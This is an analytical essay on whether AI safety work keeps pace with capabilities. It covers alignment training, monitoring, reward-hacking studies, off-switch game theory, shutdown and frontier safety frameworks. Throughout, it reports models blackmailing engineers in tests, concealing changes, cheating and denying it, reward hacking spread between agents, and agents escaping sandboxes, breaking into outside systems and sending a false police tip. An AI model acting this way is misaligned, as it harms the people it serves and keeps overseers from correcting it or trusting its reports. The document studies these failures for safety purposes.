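One reason to expect safety to lag is that researchers cannot examine a dangerous model until somebody has built it. One well-known failure gives an idea of the delay. In 2025 Anthropic put AI models into fictional dilemmas in which they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never done so. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Haiku 4.5 in October, so the company needed about five months to eliminate blackmail in these tests.

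Fixing the underlying problem took longer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the report on this work, compares several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of trials across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The team first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model resisted very similar temptations, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1 per cent.

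The researchers then reached the same level with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, made up of conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

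Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in other audits the team had held back. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such material. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, released two months later. A perfect score on the original test was therefore weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

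Still, these experiments weaken the claim that safety researchers must wait until a dangerous model exists. Kutasov and colleagues worked on older models, and Anthropic used their methods to train newer ones. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool that developers can prepare in advance, which is to train a model on documents discussing a specification of how it should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

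Anthropic has also made quick progress in keeping agents within their limits. In one set of tests, the company deliberately weakened a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model, and counted how often the model used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's report *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says this happened in 39 per cent of scenarios with Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and 3.1 per cent with Mythos 5.2, released in November. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 3.3 per cent. Mythos 5.2 therefore overstepped its limits about one-thirteenth as often as its less capable predecessor. However, it voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so the test is a weaker guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The total number of incidents also depends on how much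 a model is used. If companies gave Mythos 5.2 twenty times as much work as Mythos 5, and both behaved as they did in the test, Mythos 5.2 would overstep more often in total.

Meanwhile, new failures keep appearing. After the blackmail scores improved, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog searched simulated workplaces for other harmful behaviour and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. Finding these failures in simulations is a success for safety research, but some problems reach the real world even when developers know of them. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security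 efforts* (2026) attributes these actions to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models.

Some failures depend on how people use models, so tests on a single agent can miss them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others.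 Discovering this required the idea of testing agents in groups, but Vaid could do it with existing models rather than building a more dangerous one.

The delay between finding a failure and fixing it is sometimes only a few months, but how much that matters depends on how fast capabilities improve. If they improve twice as fast, they advance as much during a five-month delay as they used to in ten months.

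### Checking whether safety work has succeeded

It is usually easier to show that a model can do something than that it will never do something. One correct proof shows that a model can prove a theorem, but showing that a model almost never deceives its users takes many trials. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million, which may be necessary for an agent that can do serious harm, takes about three million clean trials, all representative of real use.

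The trials often don't represent the situations developers want to know about, because those include ones they have not thought of. Jack Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, studying what goes on inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training can carry over to very different situations, which is compatible with Lindsey's claim that it often doesn't. He gives no rate, but his judgement is more credible because he is criticising his own company's methods.

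Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, came to a similar view a year earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. These opinions are consistent if the methods that work now depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour.

Developers currently rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Here a gain in capability directly reduces control, so the same change can move the two terms of the gap formula in opposite directions. Asking a model what it did is no substitute for reading its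 reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

Interpretability could solve this problem if researchers could read a model's intentions from its internal activity. Anthropic's team spent years trying to understand models completely by breaking them down into parts. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding out what caused past incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to a focus on practical problems. Two leading teams have thus put less weight on complete understanding while models were advancing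 quickly, so understanding looks to be lagging behind capabilities. But the change may also improve control sooner, since a detector can be useful even if nobody can explain the whole model.

The best-supported reason to expect safety work to lag behind capabilities is that it is hard to check, though some kinds are much harder to check than others. For example, checking whether a model escapes from a sandbox is about as easy as checking whether a program runs.

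### What competition rewards

Companies sell capabilities, so one might expect them to underinvest in safety. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results that allow a comparison between developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

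| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best and worst results differ by a factor of almost 80. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so on this measure greater capability does not have to mean less control. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete as hard as anyone, hold the seven best places. Competition may even have helped, since customers dislike agents that delete their colleagues' files. But competition gives companies less reason to prevent failures that customers don't notice or that harm somebody else.

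The spread is also evidence of a lag that averages hide. A safety method protects people only from the models whose developers use it successfully, so for dangers that a single bad model could cause, the least safe models matter more than the safest ones. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Their developers can release better versions but cannot recall the old ones.

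A company can also narrow the gap by holding capabilities back. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had limited the skills of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas such as improving the design of language models, they perform at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. Breunig thinks the motive could be both safety and commercial advantage. Anthropic had earlier secretly made Fable 5 less effective at machine-learning work for its users, but stopped after researchers protested. A leading company therefore has some room to put safety first despite competition, at least on a few skills, though it loses some trust by doing so.

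### Using AI to speed up safety research

The main reply to these worries is that AI can do safety research too. If AI models make capability researchers several times as productive, they might do the same for people working on control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this idea in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He contrasts recursive self-improvement with a second feedback loop, in which AI strengthens three things that keep AI progress safe: methods for building and using capable systems safely, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to restrain capability development when necessary. He hopes the second loop can keep up with the first, or hold it back.

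Whether safety work keeps pace depends heavily on what Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, a period in which AI systems can help enormously with safety but could not yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. The strategy is to get as much safety work as possible out of AI during this period and to make the period last. This does not fully replace slowing down, because AI can do less safety work in a shorter sweet spot.

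There is now evidence that AI can do some safety work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve its method.

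The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The agents might have learned only to raise the scores, so the researchers also tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, produced methods that performed worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

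Eight hours is short for a research project, so the comparison shows little about what people could do in a few months. More importantly, the team chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with tasks such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, where people could misjudge an automated researcher's work and miss its errors. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automated research as a way for safety work to keep pace, but concedes that the success of alignment research is enormously hard to measure, even where particular failures are easy to count.

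Whether AI speeds up safety research at least as much as capability research depends partly on how much of each it can do. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate. Suppose AI does every task it can handle ten times as fast. If it can handle 80 per cent of capability research but only 50 per cent of safety research, capability research goes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times. If most of the remaining time in safety research goes to checking results, better checking tools would narrow the gap more than better ideas for training.

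Extra labour may speed up safety research more than capability research, because safety experiments can need less compute. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study needed half an hour on one chip, while important capability experiments can require thousands of chips. Under the rule of thumb that Kwa borrowed, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, ten times as much labour makes capability research 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If the weight were 0.8 in safety research, the same increase would make it 6.3 times as fast. The 0.8 is only an example, but a higher weight is plausible for safety work that consists of small experiments. It is less plausible for work on failures that appear only in the largest models.

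People also have to be able to trust the results. Carlsmith considers the possibility that a misaligned system would do honest work on capabilities but quietly sabotage work on safety. People would quickly notice sabotaged capabilities research because the resulting models would perform badly, but they might not notice a subtle flaw in a safety method until it failed in use. Objective benchmarks, checks by unrelated models and human review reduce this danger, though they work least well on the problems where people most need help. Sabotage is less of a concern if the systems doing the research are too weak to plan it, or if earlier alignment work has succeeded.

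Finally, companies have to devote enough AI labour to safety and leave time to apply the results to new models before releasing them. The same model can work on either safety or capabilities, so companies can choose how to divide its labour. Speeding up both equally may not be enough, because if capabilities were already rising faster than control and AI triples both rates, the gap grows three times as fast. For the gap to stop growing, AI has to speed up safety work more than it speeds up capabilities, or somebody has to slow capabilities down.

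### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Three philosophers have argued that safety work could do harm precisely by succeeding. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle asks whether AI safety is a climb to Armageddon, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. From four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

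1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not provide safety measures. The authors regard this as a puzzle and ask which premise their readers would reject. It does not help to reply that safety work makes disasters rarer, because rarer disasters give AI more time to grow before the first one. An optimist has to hold that safety can improve faster than the danger grows.

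Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that. Every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people or devices. Each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage requires no precision. And even if AI strengthens safety and danger equally, their balance will fluctuate, so danger will sometimes be ahead. The later this first happens, the worse the result. This last point is a good reason not to be satisfied with safety that keeps pace only on average.

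But none of this makes failure certain. If the chance of a catastrophe stayed at 10 per cent a year, one would eventually happen. If it started at 10 per cent and halved each year, the chance of never having one would be about 81 per cent. Halving the risk every year may be too much to hope for, especially if capabilities keep growing. But if failure is uncertain, the case against a safety measure depends on whether the harm it adds outweighs the risk it removes. A measure that doubles the harm of the first catastrophe is still worth having if it cuts the chance of any catastrophe by more than half.

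The third premise, that safety work makes failures worse by leading companies to build more powerful AI, is doubtful as well. Withholding safety research helps only if companies then hold back on capabilities. The cheating rates of some released models suggest that companies do not always wait for safety before advancing, and withholding research from such companies would leave their models just as powerful and less safe. The premise is also false for safety measures that limit how powerful models become, such as a cap on capabilities. Other measures limit the damage a failure can do. For example, an agent without access to a power grid cannot bring it down, however badly the agent fails.

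Safety measures can hide small failures without fixing their causes. For example, training a model on near-copies of a blackmail test improved its score and gave developers more reason to trust it, but left its behaviour elsewhere largely unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

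## Stopping or correcting a system that is already running

When safety training fails, people have to stop the system or correct it while it is running. They must notice that something is wrong, decide to step in, carry out the decision, and confirm that no copy is still running. Each step adds delay, so a switch that works in ten seconds does little good if nobody uses it until three weeks after the first sign of trouble.

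### Notice, decide, act, confirm

People can notice a problem only if they have a record of what the system is doing and a person or program checks it in time. They miss problems when the checks come days later, when harmful work looks like ordinary work, or when the system hides what it has done. Problems also get harder to notice as models write out less of their reasoning.

Stopping a system requires someone with the authority to decide. An engineer can end a test run alone, but a company's leaders would decide whether to withdraw a model that millions of people use, and governments would decide how to respond to a worldwide attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players had to work out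 what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response. Decisions can also fail because the warning signs are ambiguous, false alarms have made staff complacent, or the people who saw the signs are not the people who decide.

Stopping a running AI system requires control over the machines it runs on. Staff can end the program, block its network access, revoke its passwords or cut the power. These measures fail if the system has taken over the accounts staff would use to stop it, or if so much else depends on the same machines that nobody is willing to switch them off.

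To confirm that a system has stopped, its developer needs a complete list of copies, including old versions and backups. Agents may also leave behind accounts, passwords or notes that other agents can use later. Searching its own data centres for these is tedious but possible for a developer. Proving to a rival state that it has deleted a model's weights is much harder.

Correcting a system takes the same steps, except that the developer retrains the model, tightens its restrictions or goes back to an earlier version. Retraining can take weeks, so it is usually safer to stop the system first.

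### "Just unplug it"

People who say "just unplug it" have a good point about how easy it is to shut down a model. A model is a computation, and it ends when its chips lose power. Frontier models need many specialised chips, usually in large data centres that are hard to hide. An agent can also seem harder to stop than it is. It may be active on computers in fifty countries while the model directing it runs in one building, and switching off the machines there stops the model's work everywhere.

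But unplugging a system works only if somebody has noticed the problem, knows which machines to switch off and can bear to lose whatever else runs on them. It does not undo what the system has already done, and it fails if another copy is running elsewhere. Much therefore depends on who holds the weights:

| Where the model runs | Who can see what it does | Who can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
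| In its maker's data centres | The maker, for every user | The maker, for all users at once | Changes the model has made to other systems |
| On a customer's own machines | The customer | The customer, perhaps at the maker's request | Backups and copies the maker does not know of |
| Anywhere, as an open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy | Each holder, for that copy only | All the other copies |

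A company that serves a model from its own data centres has the most control. It can cut off one user, block one kind of request or replace the model for everyone overnight. The main obstacle is the disruption to customers who rely on the model.

Some customers, such as banks and armies, may want to run a model on their own machines so that their data stays on site. The maker then sees little of what the model does and has to ask the customer to switch it off. Many other agents appear to run locally, but the program on the customer's computer sends each step to a model in the maker's data centre, so the maker can still stop the agent by refusing its requests. Any script the agent has already started will keep running without the model.

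No one can shut off every copy of an open-weight model from one place. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, and few people have enough chips to run a large one at home, but neither obstacle removes the copies people already have. Once open-weight models have a skill, withdrawing the closed models that had it first no longer makes the skill unavailable.

The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives a rough idea of how long a new capability can still be withdrawn. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the overall lag at about three months in December 2026. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill on 1 January. With a three-month lag, its maker would have until about the beginning of April to withdraw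 the skill before open-weight models caught up. If the skill is hacking, it would have until July or August.

Other estimates differ, partly because they use other tests. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, shows the lag shrinking from nearly 10 months in late 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. If developers tune their models to the public tests, the private tests may be a better guide, which would make the lag longer than the headline figures suggest.

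The window is also longer for a company that finds a dangerous skill before release, since these lags count from the day the closed model came out. If somebody steals the weights, the window closes at once. An open-weight model with the same skill may be well behaved, so the end of the window means only that nobody can take the skill back. Open-weight models can already do serious hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

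### Why a system might resist

A system can resist correction without any wish to survive. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a report by Friday, and the agent can foresee that staff will switch it off on Wednesday. If its only goal is to finish the report, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, because it cannot write the report while it is off. It also has a reason to resist retraining, since an agent retrained to do something else will not finish the report either. The same reasoning applies to almost any task that takes time.

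To act on this reasoning, a system has to plan far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter, recognise that one is coming and be able to prevent it. Even a very capable system would have no reason to resist if its task were nearly over, or if its training had taught it that an instruction to stop overrides the task. The Jerusalem Post reported that other developers' models misbehaved much as Claude did in the 2025 blackmail tests. People dispute how much such artificial scenarios prove, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised the same doubt about a later test.

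A system may also accept correction because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this idea with a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take an action without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it does not know for certain what that is.

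Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A human who knows which it is will allow the good action and block the bad one, so the expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human knows something that it does not. The benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting at once is worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 10p:

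| p | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring over the next best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Once p exceeds two-thirds, the gain from asking is 20 × (1 − p), which falls to zero as p reaches 1. Well before then, a small drawback to asking, such as a delay, makes acting at once the better choice.

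Human error has the same effect. If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, then at p = 0.99 deferring is worth about 8.9 and acting at once is still worth 9.7, so a robot whose only goal is to help would bypass the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, because the original paper's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers limited information, which is closer to the position of people supervising a system that knows more than they do.

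The robot may also be overconfident. If it is 99 per cent sure that its actions will turn out well, but they do so only 60 per cent of the time, it will act at once and average −2, whereas deferring to a well-informed human would have averaged 6. An off switch is most valuable when a system is confidently wrong, but in this game such a system has almost no incentive to keep the switch working.

The model is more useful as advice to designers than as a forecast, because nobody builds today's language models to calculate expected values in this way. The result also depends on the robot having the human's good as its goal. A system with a different goal learns nothing useful from the human's choice, so uncertainty about what the human wants gives it no reason to wait.

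### How quickly people stopped AI agents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give an idea of how long the steps take in practice. In all of them, companies or official testers were running the agents themselves:

| Incident | Time until detection | Time from detection to containment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 8 days | 5½ hours until staff began stopping the runs, 10 days until they shut down the last known version |
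| Agents act against outsiders in a UK government test | Up to 3 days | 1 hour |
| Claude breaks into an outside system in January | About 7 months | The test had long since ended |
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | 81 days until the police knew | The police website had already marked it as spam |

The most serious incident involved OpenAI's agents. In July, during a cybersecurity test, they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Suspicious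 activity on OpenAI's internal network set off an alarm there on 19 July, and staff linked it to the break-in the next day.

The alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours or so, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which gave them more power over the machines they were running on. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible and locked away its weights. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. Finding every version took much longer than stopping the tests, even though the company was searching its own systems.

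The response was slower than a count from 19 July suggests, because a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop. The first runs were stopped 22 days after that alert, and in that time the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who responded to a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were. They closed the routes they knew about and tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents had found new routes to the internet by the next day.

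Most of this delay came from deciding whether to stop the runs. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble and could have stopped them in June. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must report upwards and who may halt a run. Stopping the runs did not correct the model. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, because models were sometimes rewarded after using unintended methods. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training the model and others derived from it.

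The article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to help with the clean-up because the safeguards on hosted models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, defenders also keep their access to it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5. An alert went off on the morning of 28 July, three days after this behaviour began, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the tests live. In the worst case, the agent failed because a volunteer on a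 software project refused its malicious code. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow.

Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a supposedly closed test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, that came to light only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This gives some reassurance about the past, but searching old transcripts can only find incidents after they happen, too late to stop them.

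In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, reached restricted data, got round limits on its web access and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

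An AI system's harmless-looking action can go unreported for months, as one of the milder cases shows. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it told a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police objected to the delay of more than two months. The spam filter limited the harm, but a false tip that reached a detective could have done damage long before October.

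People can be slow to notice human misuse of AI as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors had unauthorised access to Anthropic's models for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

These cases are good evidence that people can stop today's hosted systems within hours once they have noticed a problem and decided to act. But they are a biased sample, because they include only incidents that someone found. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than public models have, and OpenAI believes the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

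The cases are much weaker evidence about systems that try to avoid being stopped. Loss of control comes in degrees, and these agents were trying to finish tasks rather than keep themselves running. Anthropic found that Claude worked alone in all four of its break-ins, never hid its actions and sometimes tried to stop the task. But one of AISI's agents edited its earlier posts to look harmless after somebody challenged it. And on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping the earlier agents had not removed everything they had built.

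Developers have responded by trying to detect and stop problems sooner. Anthropic now runs a program that monitors tests in real time. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut the delay from days to seconds, at least for behaviour the program can detect. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents a model from sending a false tip during a test, but the tests also reveal less about how it behaves online.

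### If an AI has already spread

In the 2026 incidents, the operators knew which machines to switch off. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a far worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a large scale. It examines three last-resort measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

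One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Even if they did not, the measure would make sense only if it damaged the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight back.

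Another option is to shut down the internet. This could make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but the internet has so many redundant routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed. A partial shutdown would still cut off services that people depend on, and copies already on local machines could keep running. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to find and disable the rogue one. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, since the programs might fail against a sophisticated AI or escape control themselves.

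He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they would not reach the whole world. His findings are therefore not evidence against unplugging a system whose location people know. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a spread matters most.

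## Whether AI companies can stop themselves

A developer can keep a dangerous AI model from spreading if it stops work while the model is still on the developer's own machines. Twelve developers have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, that set out how they would deal with such a model. Under these policies, a company tests its models and compares the results with a capability threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards that meet a certain standard, and if it can't, it has to stop work.

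OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

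### Weak points in the halting rules

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company scored more than 50 per cent for its promise to halt if safeguards proved inadequate. Four reached that score:

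| Company | What it promised | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt development at the Critical threshold | No promise to withdraw a model already in use |
| Anthropic (before February 2026) | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about models already in use |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | That it "may" temporarily shut a system down | Optional, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

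The other eight scored 25 per cent or less.

Under Meta's condition, a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from its duty to stop. Anthropic similarly reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had already created the same danger, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment. Although each exception makes sense for one company, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all of them if every company has one.

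The rules can also take effect too late. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. By the time a model meets that definition, it could already attack the computers it runs on or be stolen. To stop sooner, a company needs a safety margin. Suppose danger begins at 80 points on a test and models gain up to 15 points between evaluations. The company then has to act at 65. If progress doubles in speed and the company tests no more often, it has to act at 50. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for saying how often they would test, so most frameworks lack information this calculation needs.

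Most of the companies explained how they decide whether a model may go ahead. But the people who decide usually also stand to lose from a halt, and few frameworks assign anyone independent to check those decisions. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, not what they did, and a company can halt without having promised to. California law may even discourage clear promises, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework.

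### Delaying a release and halting development

In 2026 companies held back several models, but mostly they delayed a release while development went on. The runaway train argument is about development, and a company that keeps a model from its customers can still use it for research and train a stronger one. The model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Still, a delay limits misuse and gives other people time to prepare.

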